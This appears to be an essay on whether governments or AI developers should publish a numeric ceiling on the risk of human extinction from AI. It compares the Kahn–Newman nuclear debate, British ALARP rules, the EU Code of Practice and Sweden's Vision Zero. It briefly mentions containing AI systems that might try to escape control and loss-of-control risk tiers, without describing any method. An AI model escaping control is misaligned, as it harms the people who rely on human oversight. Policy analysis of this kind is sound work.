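The phrase "an acceptable level" gives even less information about the size of the risk, but it implies that some level would be acceptable. Objectors fear that a published ceiling would imply the same thing, and the phrase does so without giving a figure that anyone could dispute. Christiano was warning about the risk, and few listeners would have taken the phrase as approval. The effect is different in a company's own safety policy, because the company then decides whether its risk is acceptable.

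In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five developers' frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025 and found that no developer stated how much residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, it would accept. They wrote for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning about superintelligence, but speak only for themselves. They think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence at the present level of understanding.

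Collman and colleagues show how a risk can be left out of a company's commitments without anyone explicitly accepting it. Anthropic had left out the danger from highly persuasive models because it thought people did not yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues answer that a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would justify leaving it out, but that a lack of understanding would not. They say the petroleum industry often requires either a plan to reduce a documented risk or a manager's signature explicitly accepting it. Without that step, a risk can become routine before anyone has to defend it.

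OpenAI's framework of December 2023 allowed the company to release models whose risk it rated "medium" after safeguards, and to keep developing models that it rated "high". Collman and colleagues thought this was far too much risk, but they called stating the tolerance "better than silence".

### Herman Kahn and James Newman

People had much the same argument about nuclear war. Herman Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he estimated how much of the United States would survive nuclear wars of different sizes. In one table, he listed outcomes ranging from 2 million dead and one year of recovery to 160 million dead and a hundred years of recovery, and asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. Kahn thought the difference between the best and worst of these outcomes was worth planning for.

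James Newman, who had edited a popular anthology on mathematics, reviewed Kahn's book in *Scientific American* in March 1961. He pretended to doubt that Kahn existed and called the book "a moral tract on mass murder". Better arithmetic would not have satisfied him, because he saw the calculation itself as part of planning and justifying the crime.

Kahn offered the magazine an article in reply. The editor, Dennis Flanagan, declined it and said he would rather think about how to prevent such a war. Kahn then published *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), in which he compared his critics to respectable Victorians. He argued that forced prostitution had lasted longer in England than on the Continent, partly because the English could not discuss it openly.

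Kahn was right that silence doesn't stop the calculating. Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND analyst, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he saw a top-secret estimate from the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the spring of 1961. It predicted that the American war plan would kill 275 million people in the Soviet Union and China almost at once, rising to 325 million within six months. While Newman's readers were appalled by Kahn, the government had its own figures, which citizens could not object to because they had never seen them.

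Kahn's book also contains an anecdote that both sides could use. He asked Americans how many American lives the country should be willing to lose to keep its promise to defend Europe. They usually began by saying that nothing would deter the United States. After about fifteen minutes, most of them settled on a number between 10 and 60 million. Newman's side could point out how quickly ordinary people had started to bargain over 60 million deaths. But their first answer had no limit, so they became stricter by naming a number. Kahn was reporting informal conversations he led himself, so they are weak evidence for either side.

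Newman's charge was broader than the objection to a ceiling on extinction risk, because it would apply to anyone who estimates a catastrophe's death toll in order to plan for it. People who object to a ceiling can welcome such estimates and still refuse to say how much risk is tolerable. Kahn's defence of calculation is therefore only a partial defence of a ceiling.

### No number, a hidden number and a refusal

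A company that publishes no numeric tolerance may never have chosen one, may have a private one, or may refuse to run the risk at all. The reply about silence treats these very different cases alike. Stelling and colleagues read only published frameworks, so their scores can't distinguish a company with no number from one with a private number.

A company that never set a numeric tolerance can be accused of recklessness, because it continues without knowing what would make it stop. But it has not taught the public to regard any level of risk as normal.

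People who work with a hidden number can get used to it, while the public stays as easily shocked as the jury in the Chevrolet Malibu case. The company can also change the number without the public noticing. Collman and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that developers who don't publish their numbers at least give them to auditors and regulators in closed sessions. The auditors and regulators would need the skill to spot bad numbers and the power to halt the work. This would avoid repeating the numbers to the public, but the public would have to trust the people checking them.

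A company that says it accepts no risk of extinction but keeps building must either believe that its risk is zero or be saying something false. A citizen can consistently say the same thing because she isn't building anything. Supporters of a ceiling sometimes want her to name a figure too, because everybody accepts some risk. But their argument applies only to those who keep building, and she wants everyone to stop.

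### Testing "just as much"

Even if developers impose an unstated risk without debate, their silence doesn't necessarily lead people to treat it as ordinary. Nobody published an extinction ceiling in the years before Coxon resigned, yet a majority of Americans told pollsters in 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Their habits adjusted despite their worry, since many of them went on using chatbots. Nobody knows whether a ceiling would have changed the worry or the habits.

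Silence has prevented debate about how much risk a developer may run and whether a given model stays within that limit, but people have still argued loudly about whether anyone should build the technology. Winner would say that the lack of a number helps to keep them on that question.

Silence also preserves a taboo. While no official number exists, the only respectable public position is that nobody may gamble with everyone's life, and developers have to talk as though they agree. Critics can shame them by that standard, as Newport did when he accused Anthropic of threatening billions of people. A published ceiling makes a second position respectable, which is that the gamble is permissible if the chance of extinction is low enough. This is a real drawback of publishing a number, even though developers already run the risk.

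A developer that publishes no numeric tolerance can't be held to one. California's SB 53 lets the state fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. A developer that writes "one in a million a year" gives the state something to enforce, while one that writes "acceptable" gives it much less. The law therefore gives developers a reason to be vague, which explains their silence at least as well as moral scruples do. Stelling and colleagues argue that developers should accept this legal exposure because frameworks exist to make them accountable.

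A published number is also easier to attack. Developers might fear that people would call their figures wrong, and Collman and colleagues answer that this is, to some extent, "the whole point". They expect an honest estimate of the total risk to look so bad that it would discourage investors and lead politicians to ask whether the companies should exist. They therefore see a published tolerance more as an admission of risk than as permission to impose it. This argument works when a developer has to reveal the number it already uses. It is weaker when a government adopts the number, because a government's figure carries more authority than a company's admission.

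A government that stays silent this year can publish a tolerance next year, but it can't make people forget one it has already published. This favours waiting, but the expected harm from waiting grows with the danger. Suppose a published tolerance would cut the yearly chance of extinction by a tenth. If that chance is 1%, each year of silence adds about 8.3 million expected deaths. If it is one in a million, each year adds about 830. People who think the danger is large should therefore be much less willing to accept silence, even if they believe everything objectors say about taboos.

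No one can show that silence normalizes extinction risk just as much as a published tolerance does. Silence probably does less to make the public comfortable with the risk, but it also does little to reduce it. The defensible version of the reply is that silence leaves developers free to set the level of risk alone, with nothing for anyone else to check.

### Asking for a ban

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably. Its signatories included Hinton and another AI pioneer, Yoshua Bengio.

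The signatories say plainly that the present risk is too high, so their position is not silence. It also differs from a ceiling, which permits any project whose estimated risk is low enough. The prohibition forbids a kind of project without waiting for an estimate, so a developer who calculated a risk of 0.8 in a million could not use that figure to get an exemption. The signatories also reject the assumption, made by supporters of a ceiling, that development will continue. They would say that this is the point in dispute.

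The statement does postpone a question about numbers. Before anyone could lift the ban, scientists would have to agree that development was safe, and some might mean a risk below one in a thousand while others meant one in a billion, so a numeric tolerance might come up again. By then people would presumably know more about the technology, and whoever wanted to start would bear the burden of proof. A permanent ban would never need such a number, though officials would still have to define superintelligence and decide how certain they had to be that nobody was building it.

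No government has adopted such a ban, so its supporters also need a view on what developers should do in the meantime. They can ask for disclosure without contradicting themselves. Collman and colleagues think superintelligence is likely to end in disaster, but they still want every developer to publish its estimates of the risk and the level it would accept, because they expect the figures to strengthen the case for stopping. Campaigners who fear the figures would make the danger look manageable can ask only for the ban. The two groups disagree about how the public would respond to the figures, and researchers could measure that response.

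### Three announcements

An experiment could compare the effects of a numeric limit, a limit described only as "an acceptable level" and no stated limit. Every participant would read that a company was about to release a more powerful AI model and that some experts feared such systems could cause human extinction. One group would also read that the government blocks any model whose yearly chance of causing extinction is above one in a million. Another would read that the government blocks any model whose risk is above "an acceptable level". A third would read nothing about a limit. The researchers would then ask participants how alarmed they were, whether the company should go ahead, and whether they would sign a petition to stop the release.

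The comparison between the number and the phrase matters most, because both groups read about a limit and only the wording differs. If the phrase made people as willing to let the company proceed as the number did, the wording that developers already use would do the harm that objectors fear, without providing a figure to check. If the number made people noticeably more permissive than the phrase did, the objectors would have evidence that the figure itself does the harm. Comparing both groups with the one that read about no limit would show whether any mention of a limit reassures people.

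A second stage could test accountability. All participants would learn that an independent team had estimated the model's yearly risk at five in a million, and that the company had released it anyway. The researchers would ask them whether anyone had broken a rule and what should happen next. People who had read the number could see that the model's risk was five times the limit, while those who had read the phrase would have to decide for themselves whether five in a million was acceptable.

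The claim that silence normalizes risk "just as much" is also hard to test statistically. A small study can miss a real difference between two groups, so failing to find one doesn't show that the groups are the same. If about half the people in each group would let the company proceed, researchers would need roughly 1,700 people per group, or about 5,100 across three groups, to have a good chance of confirming that two groups match to within five percentage points.

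It isn't clear that anyone has run this experiment. The studies of taboo trade-offs come close because they measured outrage, but they concerned hospital budgets. The mock-jury studies compared a numeric cap with no cap, but the caps were on damages. Having people read a short text once wouldn't show how a year of compliance notices affects them, but a government considering publishing a ceiling could run the first stage in a few weeks, before it chose the words of its announcement.

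## How a limit could be worded and set to meet the objection

A government that publishes a ceiling on extinction risk must also decide how to word it, who sets the figure, what developers whose risk is below it must do, and how it can be changed. Some of these choices weaken the objection considerably, but each has a drawback.

### Calling a risk intolerable

Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the level of risk "that society is willing to accept". Publishing a ceiling in those words concedes that the ceiling endorses the risk. In a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Newman and colleagues instead look for thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless developers reduce them.

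On that model, a regulator would announce that a yearly extinction risk above one in a million is intolerable and say nothing about lower risks. Logically, this leaves open whether it accepts a risk of 0.8 in a million, just as a school's rule that pupils will be expelled for hitting a teacher doesn't imply that they may swear at one.

Wording the limit as "intolerable above one in a million" has no drawback, but it only partly answers the claim that a limit endorses the risk below it, because a regulator also expresses an attitude through what it does about that risk. It doesn't answer the rest of the objection, since a committee abroad that reads this wording would still take one in a million as its starting point.

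People also repeat a number without the explanation published with it. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) describes how British industrial firms misuse the tolerability figures of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Some firms divide the limit for one person's risk by ten because ten people are exposed, although the size of the group makes no difference to any one member's risk. The paper suggests that some companies may have forgotten what their targets meant. Its evidence is one consultancy's experience rather than a survey, but the people making these mistakes were safety engineers who had the guidance. Newspaper readers are even less likely to remember whether the regulator was describing risks above the limit or below it.

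The wording should also leave out an escape clause in the British original. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) rules out any activity in its unacceptable region unless there are "exceptional reasons" to keep it. A government that feared losing an AI race would quickly invoke that exception.

### The duty to go lower

The British duty to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether it had been reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of an underground road in a mine. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may omit a precaution only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever creates the risk, and a precaution can be compulsory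 even when the expense and effort outweigh its benefit.

According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. HSE has no formula for how far cost may exceed benefit in cases between these. It says only that the margin can be larger when the risk is greater, and that a firm can't use a lack of money as an excuse.

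This duty would be severe if applied to extinction. Suppose a developer's models carry a yearly extinction risk of 0.8 in a million, under a ceiling of one in a million, and a better containment system would halve the risk. The system would prevent about 3,300 expected deaths a year, given a world population of 8.3 billion. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, roughly what British officials use, the system is worth £6.6 billion a year. The developer would have to install it even at a somewhat higher price, because the duty excuses only costs that are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Even if the risk were one in a billion, a thousand times below the ceiling, a safeguard that eliminated it would be worth about £17 million a year.

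The duty is the best answer to the licence claim, because a developer at 0.8 in a million can no longer say that being under the limit is enough. Some British evidence suggests it works. HSE (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for nearly all workers. In 1999/2000, the actual rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and fishing on land. HSE writes that its limits "rarely bite". These averages hide the most exposed workers, and HSE derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control. Still, risk across British industry did not rise to the limit and stay there.

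The drawback is vagueness. HSE's inspectors mostly avoid the weighing exercise by comparing a firm's precautions with "relevant good practice", which regulators, employers and unions have agreed over the years. Very little such practice exists for containing an AI system that might try to escape control, so a regulator would have to argue most cases from first principles against companies that know far more than it does. The weighing also starts from an estimate of the risk, so a developer that lowers its estimate to 0.001 in a million also reduces its duty.

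The duty has a gap that matters more for AI than for mining. Under HSE's guidance, if a firm could not achieve "the very essence or ethos of the business" without a particular design, HSE could not stop the undertaking by rejecting that design. It could only ask how to make the design safer. HSE expects such cases to be rare, but a company founded to build superintelligence would be one. The duty would then govern only how the company builds it, and the ceiling alone would determine whether the company may build it at all.

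The ALARP duty does little about drift either. HSE calls it a fallacy that ALARP means continually raising standards, and it accepts looser controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is smaller than people thought. A government can also drop the duty and keep the number, as American nuclear regulators have proposed.

### Who chooses the figure

Almost everyone says that developers should not set the limit alone, including Newman and colleagues and the industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) concludes that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse". The Forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

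If a public body sets the limit, the claim that the limit endorses the risk is weaker, because no company is granting itself an allowance. This also helps with anchoring, because the first figure doesn't come from a company that has to meet it.

A limit set by a public body is not necessarily strict, though. HSE regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based that criterion on the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. So the limit is roughly the risk the country was already tolerating in one place. A legislature would be doing the same if it set its limit for AI at the level of danger present models pose.

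Consultation can also draw few responses. When HSE published its framework in draft in 1999, it received just over 150, many of them joint replies from several parties. A consultation of that size on the survival of humanity would be weak evidence of public consent. Consultation takes time too, during which there is no limit, and it gives a developer under the limit a stronger claim to have permission.

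British companies write their own tolerability criteria, but Stanley and colleagues report that sites with the potential for major accidents usually have to show that theirs are at least as strict as HSE's. An AI law could make a similar compromise by letting a developer publish its own ceiling, as long as it is no higher than the statutory one.

### What the EU asks developers to write

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in final form in July 2025, covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. A company that signs chooses how to decide whether those risks are acceptable. It must describe its method, and it may go on developing, selling or using a model only if the risks are acceptable.

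The Code does not require a numeric tolerance. For most risks, the company will define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It may add risk estimates to the tiers, and it may use other criteria for some risks that tiers don't suit. It must also apply a safety margin, but it chooses the size. Elsewhere, the chapter requires an estimate of the probability and severity of each harm, but it allows purely verbal estimates and gives "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as an example. A company could therefore comply in full without stating a numeric probability.

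The Code requires capability tiers for four named risks, including loss of control over a model. A company that offered only a ceiling on the probability of extinction would therefore not satisfy the Code on loss of control, the risk most relevant to extinction.

The Code gives no figure, so it can't anchor anyone to one, but outsiders also have no figure to dispute. It still has each developer declare its own product's risk "acceptable", which is the kind of statement the endorsement claim is about.

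CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in developers fixing the level of risk they deem acceptable beforehand, because they then can't adjust it to suit a model that is about to launch. That is partly right, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also instructs signatories to update their frameworks "as appropriate" and to record how and why in a changelog. A company could therefore loosen a tier between two releases if it wrote down a reason that the Commission's AI Office didn't challenge.

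### A ceiling that can only fall, or that runs out

The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can review their thresholds periodically to keep up with "broader evolutions in societal tolerance for risk". Such a review could lower the limit if tolerance fell. But if the public slowly got used to the danger, a review could also raise the limit, and the normalization that objectors fear would become the official reason for raising it.

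A law could instead allow the regulator to lower the ceiling but never raise it. This answers the simplest version of the claim that the limit will drift upward. A later parliament could still repeal the rule, but it would have to do so openly. The rule would not prevent less visible loosening, such as leaving some models out of the count. Because the regulator could not raise a ceiling that proved too strict, the people choosing the first number would also have a reason to choose a loose one. Everyone else would then use that high number as an anchor.

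A falling ceiling can also limit the total risk of extinction over all future time, whereas any fixed ceiling above zero permits near-certain extinction if people live under it for long enough. At a constant one in a million a year, humanity's chance of surviving a million years is about 37%, and it keeps shrinking after that. If the ceiling instead starts at one in a million a year and halves every ten years, it permits a total risk of 1 in 100,000 in the first decade, 1 in 200,000 in the next and 1 in 400,000 in the one after that, and the sum over all future time never exceeds 1 in 50,000.

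Whether an expiry date helps or harms the public depends on what expires. If the ceiling lapses and no rule replaces it, developers can escape the limit by blocking its renewal. If the permission to build more capable models lapses, a deadlocked legislature stops that development, and companies must win a vote every few years to continue. The second design constrains developers much more, but it would frighten investors and attract enormous lobbying. Legislators might also come to treat the repeated votes to tolerate a small chance of extinction as routine, which is the normalization the objection warns about.

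### Zero deaths, and 133

Since its parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, Sweden has combined an absolute aim for road safety with changing numbers. According to the Swedish Transport Administration, Trafikverket, nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road accidents, and the road system must be designed around that aim because a driver's mistake should not kill anyone. The government sets interim numeric targets under the aim.

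The first of these was to halve deaths by 2007, and Sweden missed it by a wide margin. It met the next one, a further halving by 2020, according to the ITF, the transport body linked to the OECD. In February 2020, according to Rizzi, the government set a new target of halving the 2017 to 2019 average by 2030. That means a fall from 266 deaths a year to at most 133.

Hardly anyone would read Sweden's target of 133 deaths as approval of those deaths. The official aim is zero, and the target is well below the current toll, so it works as a demand for fewer deaths. The targets have also become stricter, and Sweden has kept the aim of zero after missing one target and meeting another. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that published numbers drift upwards, though it is only one case.

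Sweden's road deaths fell from 259 in 2015 to 203 in 2025, or about 2.4% a year. Trafikanalys (Transport Analysis in English), the government's transport statistics agency, calls the 2025 figure the lowest since the Second World War. Reaching 133 by 2030 would take a fall of about 8% a year. Transport Analysis (2025) had earlier said that halving deaths by 2030 "appears realistic" if current trends continue, but that now looks optimistic.

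It is also hard to show that the declaration of zero saved lives. Between 2012 and 2021, road deaths fell by 26% in Sweden and by 25% across the EU, according to the European Commission's *Country Profile Sweden* (2024). Sweden's roads were already among the safest in Europe, so a similar reduction was probably harder to achieve there.

One quiet change is that since 2010 the official count has left out suicides, of which there were 21 in 2024, fewer than usual, according to Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025). The 2030 target is unaffected because its baseline leaves them out too, but the change probably made the 2020 target a little easier to meet. There may be a good reason to count accidents separately from suicides, but the change still shows that a target can become easier to meet without its number changing.

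A government could copy this for AI by declaring that no chance of extinction is acceptable and publishing a series of falling ceilings. But Sweden has never said how many deaths would make it close the roads. When it missed its 2007 target, it set another and kept the roads open. Its targets are goals, which are compatible with an aim of zero because they don't give anyone permission to proceed. A ceiling on extinction risk is supposed to stop any project that exceeds it, so it also gives projects below it permission to continue. Sweden can also count its road deaths each year, while a government would have to rely on someone's estimate of the chance of extinction.

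### Publishing estimates and no limit

A government could avoid naming a tolerance. It might appoint an independent panel to publish a yearly estimate, for example that the annual risk of extinction from AI is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50, and have a minister add that no figure in that range is acceptable.

This answers three of the claims almost completely. The government has not approved any level of risk, and there is no limit for a developer to be within or for anyone to raise. Anchoring is still possible, because an estimate of 1 in 50 might make a later limit of 1 in 1,000 look strict.

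The drawback of this form is that the estimate triggers no action. Developers would be as free to proceed if the panel reported a risk of 1 in 2 as if it reported 1 in a billion. Somebody would still decide whether each model went ahead, without having said in advance what would change their mind. This form may suit campaigners for a ban, but it is of little use to an official who must soon decide whether to block a particular model.

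### The same number in two texts

Suppose an invented company, Meridian, publishes this in its safety policy:

> We accept a probability of up to one in a million per year that our models cause human extinction. A model within this limit is ready for release. We will review the limit as technology and competition develop.

After two years of public consultation, an equally invented parliament passes this:

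> (1) If the annual probability of human extinction from a developer's models is above one in a million, it is intolerable, and the Authority must halt development of the models.
>
> (2) A lower probability is not automatically acceptable. The developer must reduce it further unless the developer proves that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.
>
> (3) The Authority may lower the figure in subsection (1) but may not raise it.
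>
> (4) Permission to train models more capable than those now on the market ends after three years unless Parliament renews it.

The claim that a limit endorses the risk is right about Meridian's text. Meridian uses the word "accept" for a risk that it creates itself, and by "ready for release" it means that it will make no further effort. The statute disclaims approval of anything, and subsection (2) supports the disclaimer by requiring developers to spend money even when they are below the limit. If the Authority never enforced that subsection, the disclaimer would mean little.

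The statute answers the licence claim better than Meridian's policy in one way and worse in another, because it makes permission harder to get but more valuable. When Meridian cites its policy, critics will reply that the company wrote it. A developer under the statute has to defend every safeguard it left out, and it can lose that argument. But if it wins, it has the consent of an elected parliament, which Meridian never had. In either case, the press will probably report that the model passed.

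Drafting makes no difference to anchoring, because both texts leave every reader with the same figure, one in a million. The statute may well have more influence, because governments copy one another's laws more readily than they copy company policies. That influence would be welcome if the figure were strict, but the statute's careful subsections would also help a loose figure spread.

The two texts differ most in how easily the limit can be loosened over time. Meridian's board could raise its limit from one in a million to five in a million at its next meeting, using the reference to competition as an excuse. Under the statute, raising the figure takes a new Act, and the permission ends if nothing is done for three years. Neither text specifies who estimates the probability, how to combine estimates that disagree, or whether models used only inside the company count. Parliament could add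 a subsection on each of these points, but it would need to protect those subsections from loosening as well.

### What the drafting leaves in place

Suppose the best risk estimate for a new model is 0.8 in a million, and Meridian releases it. The statute makes Meridian buy a better containment system, bars it from citing the limit as proof that it has done nothing wrong, and limits its permission to three years. Parliament can call the remaining risk deplorable and make it expensive, but the law still lets the work continue despite a known chance of killing everyone, when the chance is this small.

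Removing the number doesn't help. If subsection (1) said that any probability of extinction is intolerable, the Authority would have to halt everything, because no honest estimate would be exactly zero. That would be a ban on the technology, which Parliament could have written directly. If the Authority were unwilling to halt everything, it would have to choose a ceiling itself, without a vote.

The British framework that supplied most of this drafting allows for hazards that no limit can make tolerable. HSE (2001) says that society regards some risks as unacceptable because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". HSE was criticizing methods that only balance costs against benefits, and it didn't mention extinction, but a person could reasonably put extinction in that category. Someone who did would not object to subsections (2) to (4), which all make the law stricter,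 but would object to subsection (1) even if Parliament changed the figure to one in a trillion.
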